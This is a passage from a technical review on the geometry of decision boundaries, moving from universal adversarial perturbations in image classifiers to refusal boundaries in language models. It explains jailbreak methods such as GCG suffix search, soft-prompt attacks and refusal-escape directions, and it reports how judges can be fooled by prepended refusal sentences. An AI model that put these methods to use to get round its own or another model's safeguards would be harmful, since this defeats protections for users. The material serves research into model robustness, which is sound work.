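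The experiment does not check the theorem's assumptions exactly. The theorem requires a curvature of at least κ in nearly all directions of the subspace and out to a distance ρ, but the researchers measured average curvature at the boundary point. The vectors were also longer than the theorem requires for strong curvature. If noise must be √3,072, or about 55, times as long as the distance to the boundary, then a vector a fifth as long as the noise is 11 times that distance, well above all the bounds in the table for κ = 0.25.

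The researchers also plotted normal sections for LeNet and CaffeNet along universal perturbations from the original algorithm. The boundary in these sections bent strongly towards the image, even though the algorithm does not use curvature, while the boundary along random directions was nearly flat. This is weaker evidence than the LeNet experiment, because it partly follows from the choice of vector. If a short vector changes an image's classification without pointing along the boundary's normal, the boundary in that direction has to be closer than a flat one would be.

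The subspace also explains why the same network can have very different universal perturbations. Random vectors from LeNet's curved subspace had normalised inner products below 0.1, much like the five vectors the original algorithm produced for GoogLeNet.

### Does the boundary bend towards the image?

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* is inconsistent about the sign of the curvature. According to the text, the average principal curvature is negative near natural images, but a table gives a positive average for 97% of images on LeNet and 94% on NiN. The sign still seems to flip when an image crosses the boundary, because the surface then curves the other way as seen from the image. Fawzi and colleagues used this flip to detect adversarial images, with an accuracy above 95% on GoogLeNet.

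Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature with a new method that they present as a correction of earlier ones. They tested residual networks, a more modern design than LeNet, on CIFAR-10, and defined positive curvature as bending towards the image. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In networks with ordinary training, their average tended to be negative, which means the boundary bent away from the image on average.

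A negative average is compatible with the curved-model theorem, which only requires positive curvature in some subspace. But Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature in the directions along which the boundary was closest to each image. Curvature was stronger there than in random directions, and its average still tended to be negative. This result counts against the idea that boundaries generally curve towards the image wherever an attack works. It doesn't test the theory directly, because the team found separate directions for each image and did not look for directions shared across images.

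Some of Paiton and colleagues' other results support a role for curvature. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images that contain attacks, made the boundaries flatter and more distant. This fits the link between curvature and vulnerability that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed. Paiton and colleagues also point out that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature is larger than the distance to the boundary. This is the same limit as κ ≤ 1/2, except that it excludes the case where the radius equals the distance.

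Their measurements of distance are hard to reconcile with flat boundaries. For each of 100 images, they searched for the shortest vector that changes the label, then repeated the search until they had 50 vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, and in networks with ordinary training even the later perturbations were hard to see. With ten classes and flat boundaries, there could be at most nine such directions, because only nine boundaries separate an image's class from the others, and a vector perpendicular to all nine normals would never cross any of them.

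### Distance and shape

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, including Moosavi-Dezfooli, say in their 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that the distance to the boundary, not its shape, determines how easy it is to fool a classifier at a given point. For example, a flat boundary at distance 0.5 is easier to reach than a curved one at distance 1. They add that in neural networks the curved directions and the vulnerable directions seem to coincide.

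For an attack on one image, the distance to the boundary is the right measure by definition. A universal perturbation v can't follow r(x) at every image, so its success depends on the distance to the boundary along v, which depends on both the nearest distance and the boundary's shape. The theorem fixes the nearest distance at 1 to isolate the effect of shape. The two are harder to separate in experiments on real networks. For example, adversarial training changes both, so the greater robustness of adversarially trained networks does not show which one matters.

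In the same review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warn that most research on this geometry had used images. They expect most of the findings to carry over to language in principle, but only if distance is meaningful in some representation of the text, such as a model's embeddings.

### The directions that networks use to classify

Jetley and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable along curved directions because they use the same directions to recognise objects. For each class c, the team averaged the Hessians at points on the boundary between c and other classes, which gave a set of curved directions for that class. They then moved images along these directions and recorded the scores:

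- Along the most positively curved direction, the score for c rose until it overtook the others, whether the team added or subtracted the direction.
- Along the most negatively curved direction, the score for c fell below the others, so images of c lost their label.
- Flat directions had almost no effect.

We would expect the symmetry between adding and subtracting if the boundary were curved, but not if it were flat. Jetley and colleagues suggest that it arises because contrast in photographs can be reversed without changing the object. For example, a black bird and a white bird have opposite contrast against a blue sky, but both are birds.

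When the team plotted the score for c as an image moved along one of these directions, the curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score is therefore roughly a sum G(s) + R, where s is the image's component along the direction and R depends only on the rest of the image. The second derivative along the direction is then G″(s), whatever else the image contains. Scores of this form would explain why different images share curved directions.

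To test whether networks rely on these directions for ordinary images, the team projected images onto a limited number of directions before classifying them. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions were much less useful. Several kinds of attack were also concentrated in the most curved directions.

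Removing the vulnerable directions should therefore also reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank images for AlexNet from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Perturbations that had always fooled the original network now succeeded only 42% of the time, but accuracy on clean images fell from 58% to 48%. Perturbations ten times longer succeeded 88% of the time and were still about 70 times shorter than the images.

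The results also make shared normals harder to distinguish from shared curvature. Jetley and colleagues took the leading singular vectors of a set of DeepFool perturbations, which approximate the normals, and found the same pattern of accuracy as with the curved directions.

A cylinder shows why the two subspaces can overlap. Its surface curves only around its circular cross-section, and its normals all lie in the plane of that cross-section, pointing in every direction within it. Similarly, if a boundary has the same few curved directions near most images, its normals may vary mainly within the subspace of those directions. But the overlap can't be complete, because the two subspaces gave different fooling rates on LeNet.

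### Universal perturbations as features

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) give another explanation, which does not use the boundary. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, they argue that a universal perturbation is itself a feature of some class, and that the image underneath acts as noise. They support this by comparing a network's scores for an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two.

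They first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary images. For 445 pairs, the network gave the sum of the two images the same label as one of them. In 96% of these cases, the shared label was that of the image whose scores correlated more strongly with the sum's scores.

The team then added a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" to a photograph. As in the pattern described earlier, the scores followed the perturbation rather than the photograph. They also followed a universal perturbation with no target class, but less clearly. When the perturbation was made for a single image, the scores followed the image instead. The main analysis used one randomly chosen photograph, but the paper's supplement has more examples.

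If images are only noise to a universal perturbation, the choice of images used to make one should not matter much. Zhang and colleagues therefore made perturbations, without using curvature, from images unrelated to the network's training data. These worked about as well as perturbations made from the training data.

This explanation also fits the "dominant labels" that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* attributes these labels to directions that each push images towards a particular class. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports that, for every network in its experiments, the most common label among perturbed images was the network's label for the perturbation alone.

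*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) used entropy to measure how uncertain the classification is at each layer of the network. Universal perturbations reduced the entropy significantly, which the paper attributes to dominant features that settle the class at earlier layers. At the middle layers, however, the values for clean and perturbed images overlapped. The perturbations also had a target class, so it is not surprising that they made the network more certain.

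Perturbations optimised for more images tend to contain less of the signal that networks use to classify. Park and colleagues repeated their experiment of training new networks on perturbed images, but varied the number of images for which they optimised each perturbation. The new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 74.5% with one image per perturbation to 57.4% with eight, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256 (chance is 10%).

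Zhang and colleagues contrast their explanation with the one based on curvature, but both can be correct. If a pattern raises one class's score enough on nearly every image, the boundary with that class must be close in the pattern's direction. Shared curvature is one way for this to happen.

One could tell the explanations apart by subtracting the pattern instead of adding it. If the network responded linearly to the pattern, subtracting it would lower the class's score. Along the curved directions that Jetley and colleagues identified, subtracting also raised the score. But they found those directions by looking for curvature, so perturbations made by other methods may behave differently.

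## What counts as the boundary between refusing and answering

An image classifier's decision boundary is where its top two class scores tie. A language model scores only the next token, while "refusal" and "answer" describe a whole response, so researchers have to choose how to define the boundary between them. They mostly use a judge's verdict on the response, the model's scores for the response's opening words, or the prediction of a small classifier trained on the model's activations. These methods can place the same prompt on different sides of the boundary.

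### The output boundary

Let C(y) be 1 if a judge counts the response y as an answer and 0 if it counts y as a refusal. *Furina* (Wu, Zhang and Gao, 2026) defines the compliance probability π(x) as the average of C(y) over the responses a model samples for the prompt x. The natural boundary is then π(x) = 1/2. Greedy decoding produces only one response per prompt, so π(x) is either 0 or 1, and the boundary is where it switches between them.

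There may be no prompt exactly on this boundary. The distance from a prompt to the boundary could be the smallest number of token edits that changes the verdict. But token edits to different prompts have no directions that can be compared, so the boundary has no normal. To define one, researchers have to treat the prompt's embeddings as freely adjustable vectors. Under sampling, π then changes smoothly and its gradient gives a normal, though estimating the gradient takes many samples, and most points between the embeddings of real prompts correspond to no text.

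### The opening boundary

Choose a set R of tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and a set A of tokens that usually begin an answer, such as "Sure". Define

g(x) = log P(R | x) − log P(A | x),

where P is the model's probability that the next token belongs to the set. The boundary is g(x) = 0. If the refusing tokens have a total probability of 60% and the agreeing ones 30%, g is log 2, or about 0.69.

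This is the closest match to an image classifier. Because g is smooth in the embeddings and in the activations at any layer, the normal to the boundary is in the direction of g's gradient, and the distance to the boundary is roughly |g|/‖∇g‖.

After the final layer, however, all prompts share the same normal by construction. The model computes each token's score as the inner product of the final activation h (after a normalisation step) with a fixed vector u for that token. With one token in each set, g = (u_R − u_A)·h, so the normal is u_R − u_A for every prompt. Shared normals are informative only at earlier layers or in the embeddings, where the rest of the network can orient the boundary differently for each prompt.

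### The probe boundary

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, here refusal, from the activation h at a chosen layer and token. It outputs the probability of refusal as 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), with w and b learned from examples. Its boundary is w·h + b = 0, the distance from h to the boundary is |w·h + b|/‖w‖, and the normal is w/‖w‖. The boundary is flat and has the same normal for every prompt because the researchers chose a linear classifier.

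*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes such a probe, trained on 5,234 responses that a judge had labelled. It matched the judge's label on 89% of test responses, so the probe boundary and the output boundary disagreed on about one response in nine. Moving an activation across the probe's boundary changes the probe's prediction but doesn't necessarily change the response, whereas an image that crosses a classifier's boundary gets a new label by definition. To find out whether the response changes too, researchers have to alter the activation and let the model write.

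The normal also depends on how researchers read the activations. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed two directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts at the same layer of four small chat models. One used the activation at the prompt's last token, and the other used the largest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens. The directions were 73 degrees apart on average, yet each separated the prompts well when applied to the type of activations used to compute the other.

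A probe for refusal sometimes mostly detects how the response opens. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines such a probe in Qwen3-1.7B, using refusals caused by lack of knowledge rather than by harm. When the probe's direction was passed through the model's output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and nearly all the refusals opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The difference between the average activations for refusals and answers pointed in another direction and included information about the topic. This matters because the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is also a difference of averages.

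### Agreement first, refusal later

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled responses to harmful requests from two small reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-8B. The vast majority began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. On one benchmark, a judge rated 49% of R1-7B's responses and 37% of R1-8B's as unsafe. If "Okay" counts as agreement, a boundary based on how the response opens would misclassify nearly all the safe responses.

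The first token can still influence whether the model refuses, even though it isn't a reliable sign of refusal. When Yang and colleagues forced the models to start with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", the unsafe shares fell to 20% and 4%. One could instead compute g after the reasoning, just before the answer, but the model samples its reasoning, so a single prompt would have many values of g.

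Probes have a similar problem, because their results can change from token to token. Yang and colleagues measured activations along refusal vectors taken from ordinary chat models of the same families, and found a sharp drop at the first generated token. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a later drop in reasoning models with poor safety scores, where the probe's refusal score stayed high during the reasoning and fell in the last few tokens before the answer. The two studies used different directions, so both could be right, but a claim about which side of the boundary a prompt is on has to specify the token.

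### Refusals that contain harmful content

A response can decline a request and then supply the information anyway. Under the opening boundary, this response is a refusal. Under the output boundary, its label depends on the judge. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated the model's willingness to comply rather than the quality of its help, so they could label instructions harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work.

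Automated judges can also make the opposite error and label a harmful response harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) put refusal sentences in front of 282 harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. For 38% of the responses, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of WildGuard-7B, a widely used judge, from harmful to harmless. This was more than half of the responses it had originally judged harmful. Neutral sentences had this effect on fewer than 1%.

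WildGuard's weakness probably comes from its training data, which contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, none labelled harmful. Two judges trained on more varied safe responses changed their verdict in only about 5% of cases, hardly more than with neutral sentences. A judge with WildGuard's weakness partly measures the opening of a response, so its agreement with the opening boundary would be poor evidence that openings determine outcomes.

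### Repeated samples that disagree

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and a judge labelled the responses as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests produced responses with different labels.

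Partial answers caused much of the disagreement. On average, 24.9% of requests had mixed labels, but this fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Labels were least stable for requests for copyrighted text. For 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, while no self-harm request varied that much. The judge also added some noise. With greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and the judge still labelled nine of these sets inconsistently.

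Labels were less stable at higher temperatures. The average share of requests that received mixed labels at a single temperature rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The opening boundary can explain part of this. Suppose only two first tokens are possible, one refusing and one agreeing, and that g = 2 at temperature 1. The model then refuses 88% of the time. At temperature 0.3 the odds of refusal become e^(2/0.3) to 1, and it refuses 99.9% of the time. A higher temperature leaves the tie at g = 0 in place but widens the band of prompts around it that get mixed outcomes. Later tokens can also change the outcome.

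Wu and colleagues treat such a band as a separate region between stable refusal and stable compliance. They reworded harmful requests in increasingly indirect ways and sampled eight responses to each version. For Qwen3-8B, the share of requests with at least one unsafe response was 2% for the original wording, then rose to 4%, 11%, 56% and 77% as the wording became more indirect. But this gradual rise in an average does not show that any single prompt has an intermediate π, because the same curve would appear if each request had a sharp boundary at a different level of rewording. Larsen's repeated runs of the same prompt are better evidence for the band.

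Counting an attack as successful if any of K samples succeeds also moves the output boundary. The attack then succeeds more often than not once π, the chance that a single sample succeeds, exceeds 1 − 2^(−1/K). This threshold is 50% for one sample and 8.3% for eight.

### How stable refusals are under paraphrase

If the output boundary were smooth in meaning, close paraphrases would usually get the same verdict. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested this with about 10,000 prompts, built from 2,000 harmless requests and their paraphrases. The team kept only paraphrases that automated filters rated as moderately risky, so the prompts probably lie closer to the boundary than ordinary ones. They ran the models at temperature 0 and identified refusals by stock phrases.

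For each refused prompt, the team used a separate model's sentence embeddings to find the five most similar prompts that the tested model had accepted. They scored each pair by how much the two prompts differed in the tested model's token embeddings, token probabilities and perplexity (the model's average uncertainty about the text). The "confusion rate" is the share of refused prompts with an average score of at least 0.75.

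| Model | Prompts refused | Average score | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |

Mistral and Qwen refused equally often, but their confusion rates differ by a factor of 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen's boundary is much more stable locally. The models differ less than these rates suggest, because the threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average score. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.04 in both models, so if they were normally distributed, the difference in averages alone would produce confusion rates of about 37% for Mistral and 1% for Qwen.

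A high score also may not mean instability. It rises when a model processes two prompts differently, and the accepted neighbours can be paraphrases of a different request from the refused prompt. The share of paraphrase groups containing both refused and accepted prompts would measure instability more directly. All the requests were harmless, so the study describes mistaken refusals, whereas a jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it was right to refuse.

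### Recognising harm and refusing

A model may also answer a request that its activations mark as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that harmfulness and refusal are two different signals. They are hard to tell apart on plain requests, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The team therefore looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

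When a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, its activations at the last token of the user's instruction were closer to those for other requests with the same harmfulness. At the last template token, just before the response, they were closer to those for requests with the same outcome. Removing the template tokens after the instruction also made models refuse much less, which suggests that the refusal forms at those tokens.

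According to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 had a cosine of about 0.1, so they were about 84 degrees apart. That alone is weak evidence that they represent two concepts, since Llorente-Saguer found a similar angle between two directions for the same concept. A better test is to add each direction to the model's activations. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. Zhao's team then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

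In the comments on Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post, a reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. The team replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing words associated with refusal. Their slides support this reading, since a model with the refusal direction added also answered "No" about a request to make a bomb. The unchanged "No" for harmless requests therefore doesn't prove that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same. But the two directions had opposite effects, so they are not interchangeable.

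Other evidence for the separation comes from models without a working refusal mechanism. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts were as easy to detect in chat models whose refusal direction had been removed as in the original models. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining models to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

The two signals are still connected. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs in OLMo-3, an open model. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusals about as much as swapping a larger set of moral directions, but the model's moral judgements shifted more as the set grew. Refusals in OLMo-3 seem to depend on harm in particular, while in Llama 3.1 they depended on broader moral content.

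In vision there is one boundary, because the scores that recognise an object also determine its label. In a language model, a jailbreak could cross either of two boundaries. It could make a harmful request look harmless to the model, or it could suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal signal, while *HARC* (2026) describes jailbreaks as suppressing both.

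*SEAM* (2026) reports that agents that operate a computer also often identified the harm in an action when asked, and sometimes in their own reasoning, but confirmed the action anyway. The outcome is a click, so checking the opening word or looking for a refusal phrase would not reveal it.

### Which evidence uses which boundary

| Evidence | Boundary | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rates | Output | Which internal signal changed |
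| Searches for suffixes that make an agreeing opening likely | Opening | Whether a harmful answer follows |
| Linear probes and projections onto a refusal direction | Probe | Whether the signal causes the response |
| Adding or removing a direction, then judging the response | Output, reached by a vector in activation space | Whether any prompt has the same effect |
| Paraphrase tests | Output | The boundary's shape inside the model |

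A refusal direction is a normal vector, which defines a boundary only when combined with a threshold. Neither a refusal direction nor a linear probe can show whether the boundary is curved or closed.

An attack can also move closer to one boundary without getting much closer to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they optimised their prompts, including one that searches for suffixes that make an agreeing response more likely. Human labellers looked at responses that an automated judge had flagged, and did not consistently rate those from later in the search as more harmful than earlier ones.

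## How token attacks differ from added vectors

The first two premises of the vision account are that the attacker adds a single vector to the input and that this vector has a small norm. Adversarial suffixes meet neither premise, because an attacker appends them to the request and nothing limits their size. Some other attacks on language models come closer to meeting these premises.

### Appending instead of adding

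A request of n tokens enters the model as n embeddings of D numbers each, so it is a point in nD dimensions. Appending a suffix of k tokens makes it a point in (n + k)D dimensions. The two points are in different spaces, so adding a vector to the first cannot produce the second.

In theory, padding each request with k all-zero vectors lets us treat a k-token suffix as an added vector v, which is zero on the request and equals the suffix's embeddings on the padding. The same v can be added to every request if the requests are aligned at their last token. But v isn't small. If all embeddings have about the same norm, the norm of v is about √(k/n) times that of an n-token request, so a 20-token suffix has about the same norm as a 20-token request. The image perturbations had only 4% of the norm of the images. To match that ratio, a suffix could have only one token for every 625 tokens in the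 request.

The attacker also has no reason to keep v small. In vision, the norm limit keeps the image looking the same to a person. A suffix is visible anyway, and the attacker only needs to keep the request intact so that the answer still addresses it.

Token attacks also can't move through embedding space in small steps. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 possible 20-token suffixes, but each one is an isolated point in that space.

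### How attention changes the effect

A fixed suffix doesn't add a fixed vector to the activations. The output of an attention head at a given position is a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones, with weights that sum to 1. Let o be the output at the last template token without a suffix. With a suffix, a share s of the weight goes to the suffix tokens, whose own weighted average is u. If we ignore the shift in token positions, the new output is (1 − s)o + su, so the change is

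s(u − o).

Both s and o depend on the request. From the second layer on, u does too, because the suffix tokens have already attended to the request.

Suppose that u = (−1, −1). If one request has o = (1, 0) and s = 0.5, the change s(u − o) is (−1, −0.5). If another has o = (0, 1) and s = 0.2, the change is (−0.2, −0.4). The first change is 2.5 times as long as the second, and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Real changes may be more or less alike than these, and the only way to find out is to measure activations.

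A suffix also can't change the activations at the request's own tokens, because those tokens come before it. They include the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal. The suffix can only change what later positions take from the request. Text placed before the request, such as a role-play, can also change the activations at the request's tokens.

### Searching for a suffix

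Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient to a suffix that works. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that uses the gradient only to suggest tokens.

The search looks for a suffix that makes an agreeing opening likely, so it targets the opening boundary. Its loss L is the negative log probability of a target phrase that agrees to the request and then restates it. The restatement matters because a suffix could also make "Sure" likely by changing the subject.

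Let E(w) be the embedding of token w, and let ∇L be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the suffix. If a is the current token there, replacing it with w changes the loss by approximately

(E(w) − E(a)) · ∇L.

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The method then computes the true loss for a sample of the most promising swaps and keeps the best one.

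The second step is needed because a swap can move the embedding too far for the linear estimate to be reliable. Suppose that E(a) = (1, 0) and ∇L = (2, −1). Swapping a for token b, at (0, 1), has an estimated effect of −3, and swapping it for token c, at (0.5, 0), has an estimated effect of −1. If the loss curves, b might in fact raise it by 0.5 while c lowers it by 0.8, so c would be the better choice even though b has the better estimate. DeepFool relies on the same kind of linear estimate, but it can move to exactly the point that its formula gives, whereas GCG can move only to embeddings in the vocabulary. The error in GCG's estimates depends on the curvature of the loss.

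Small differences in the search had a large effect on the results. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna, an open chat model, produce 100 specific harmful strings. GCG succeeded with 88. AutoPrompt, an older method that uses the same estimate but chooses in advance which position to change, succeeded with 25. Two methods that optimise a continuous stand-in for the tokens produced no exact matches. A failed token attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is far from the boundary, since the search may have missed a suffix that works.

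To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues sum the losses for several requests, starting with one and adding another each time the suffix succeeds. This resembles the 2017 algorithm for images, which also builds one attack from many inputs. But *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that GCG suffixes are universal even when the search uses a single request, while the image algorithm did badly even with 64 images.

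### Soft prompts

A soft prompt replaces the suffix tokens with embedding vectors that the attacker can set to any values. The attack is no longer restricted to real tokens, but it still differs from vision attacks in that it lengthens the input and has no size limit. The attacker needs direct access to the model, because a service that accepts only text cannot receive these vectors.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used gradient descent to optimise soft prompts so that the model would be likely to begin its response by agreeing. When they optimised a separate soft prompt for each request, a single free embedding was enough to succeed on at least 99.4% of requests for every model they tested. The attack took nine steps on average to get an agreeing response, which they say makes it about four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks.

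These rates come from lenient scoring. The team used phrase matching to judge responses and counted a request as jailbroken if any response during the optimisation passed. In one case, the success rate was 68.5% when they counted only the first response with the target opening, and 100% when they counted all of them.

Universal soft prompts also worked on new requests. After 90 optimisation steps on 130 requests, one soft prompt for Llama 2 succeeded on 93.6% of the remaining requests. Fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals reached 88.8%.

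The speed of these attacks suggests that discrete tokens make jailbreaks harder to find without making the model itself more robust. The results don't show whether small vectors would be enough, because Schwinn and colleagues did not limit the vectors' size or study how it affects success.

### One small vector for every token

An earlier attack meets both premises. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, added the same vector δ to the embedding of every token. A single vector for the whole input would not fit every text, because texts vary in length. Repeating δ for each token fits a text of any length and keeps the change small relative to the input.

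They tested the attack on BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier, and limited the l2 norm of δ to between 0.05 and 0.2, well below the average norm of a token embedding. The table gives accuracy on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI).

| Perturbation | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 91.8% |
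| Random vector, norm 0.2 | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| Optimised vector, norm 0.1 | 82.3% | 89.7% |
| Optimised vector, norm 0.2 | 58.5% | 49.9% |

So, as in vision, a small universal vector can exist for text, and random noise of the same size is harmless. The lowest accuracy is close to 50%, as we would expect in a balanced two-class task if δ pushed nearly every input towards the same label. This can happen with a flat boundary, as in the example with classes A and B, so we don't need to assume curvature to explain these results.

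Gao and Oates also optimised a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary, under the same norm limit. This should work at least as well as a single shared vector, since all the vectors could be equal, but it left QNLI accuracy at 90.8%. The extra freedom must have made the vectors harder to optimise or less able to generalise. Schwinn and colleagues found that the success rate of universal soft prompts for Vicuna similarly fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of embeddings grew.

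Turning δ back into text was less successful. Gao and Oates found each token's nearest neighbour after the perturbation and swapped one token per sentence. In a grammatical acceptability task, one swap turned "the bears sniffed" into "a bears sniffed", and the classifier changed its label from acceptable to unacceptable. The new label is correct, so this is not really an error. The swap is also a much larger change than δ and affects only one position.

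The experiments used classifiers, so they do not show whether a small δ would stop a chat model from refusing. The four universal attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | Change to the input | One added vector? | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image perturbation | Adds v to the pixels | Yes | About 4% of the image's norm |
| Gao and Oates's perturbation | Adds δ to each token embedding | Yes, repeated for each token | Norm of 0.05 to 0.2 per token |
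| Soft prompt | Appends free embeddings | Only with padding | None |
| Adversarial suffix | Appends real tokens | Only with padding | None |

### Counting the attacker's choices

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), by Stanislav Fort, counts bits to measure how much power an attacker loses by having to use tokens. The attacker in that paper tries to make the model predict an exact sequence of tokens, which is more demanding than getting it to comply.

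Suppose that a model's activations have d values of p bits each. An attacker who can set one token's activations freely controls dp bits. An attacker who can only choose the token controls log₂V bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary. If a bit of input buys the same amount of control over the output in both cases, the power of token attacks relative to activation attacks is

log₂V / (dp).

For d = 512, V = 50,000 and p = 16, the ratio is 15.6/8,192, or about 0.002. (The paper gives 2^2048 possible activation vectors at this width, but 512 × 16 is 8,192, which yields the ratio of 0.002.) The gap should widen in larger models. At a width of 4,096 with the same vocabulary, the ratio is about 0.0002.

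Fort measured both kinds of attack on Pythia-70M, a small open model. An attacker who controlled one token's activations could determine 24.2 output tokens, while one who controlled a single input token could determine 0.12. The token attack's figure is about 0.005 times the activation attack's, which is 2.6 times the predicted ratio. The activation attack needed about 22 bits of input per bit of output, and the token attack needed about 8.

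The prediction is good for such a simple argument, given that the two attacks differ in strength by a factor of about 200. It may be off because not all 16 bits of an activation value matter. With about six useful bits per value, the predicted ratio would match the measured one. Imperfect searches could also have distorted either measurement.

The same count suggests why image classifiers are easy targets. A perturbation that changes each of 150,000 pixel values by at most 10 has about 660,000 bits of freedom, while choosing among 1,000 labels takes only about 10 bits. A 20-token suffix has 312 bits. That is still far more than the one bit needed to choose between refusing and answering, but it gives the attacker far fewer options to search than an image does.

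Counting bits does not measure distance to a boundary, though. Fort's activation attacks have no norm limit, so they show how much a large change can control, and a small one might control much less. The published version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), therefore presents the scaling laws as upper bounds on how susceptible models are.

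### Refusal-escape directions

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) use padding so that token attacks can also be described geometrically. They represent a jailbreak as a continuous path through embedding space, from the harmful request to the finished attack. They ask whether a small step can move the model towards answering without changing how it interprets the request.

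Let X be the matrix of input embeddings, H(X) the model's final hidden state, and Y a unit vector in the space of H that points from refusing towards answering. The inner product of H(X) and Y measures how close the model is to answering. Let G be the gradient of this inner product with respect to X. If the boundary between refusing and answering is where the inner product equals some fixed value, G is normal to the boundary.

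Next, let U(X) be the subspace of input directions that affect how the model interprets the harmful content. The refusal-escape direction is

R(X) = G − P_U G,

where P_U G is the projection of G onto U(X). For example, if G = (3, 4) and U is the first axis, then R = (0, 4). So R is the part of the normal that remains after removing every component that would change the meaning. To first order, a step that preserves the meaning can move the model towards answering only through its component along R. If R is zero, no small step of this kind has a first-order effect.

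That would not rule out a token attack, because swapping a token is not a small step. Chen and colleagues also compute a separate R for each prompt, so they don't test whether different prompts share normals.

#### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tested five attacks on five open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. For each combination of attack and model, they collected 100 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request the model refused and a jailbreak version it answered. They aligned the two prompts in each pair by their shared tokens and filled the gaps with all-zero embeddings. The path is the straight line between the two aligned prompts.

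Defining R requires choosing Y and U. For Y, the team used the difference between the model's next-token scores on the two prompts, translated back into the final hidden space. For U, they used the gradient G at the plain request, before padding. This choice assumes that only the model's reading of the harm affects whether it refuses a plain request. They kept this one-dimensional U fixed along the whole path and set it to zero at the padded positions.

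They report two main results about R:

- R is zero for the plain request and clearly nonzero after padding. Chen and colleagues conclude that added tokens expose directions of escape.
- Along the path, R accounts for nearly all of the local movement towards answering. The measure is the ratio ⟨X′, R⟩/⟨X′, G⟩, where X′ is the direction of the path, and it was close to 1 for all models and attacks.

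#### How much follows from the setup

The first result follows partly from how U and R are defined. At the plain request, U equals G, so removing G's component along U leaves nothing, as the paper acknowledges. Padding adds positions where U is zero by definition, so any gradient there goes entirely into R. R is therefore nonzero whenever the added positions can affect the output. A padded harmless question should show the same pattern, but the team did not run that comparison.

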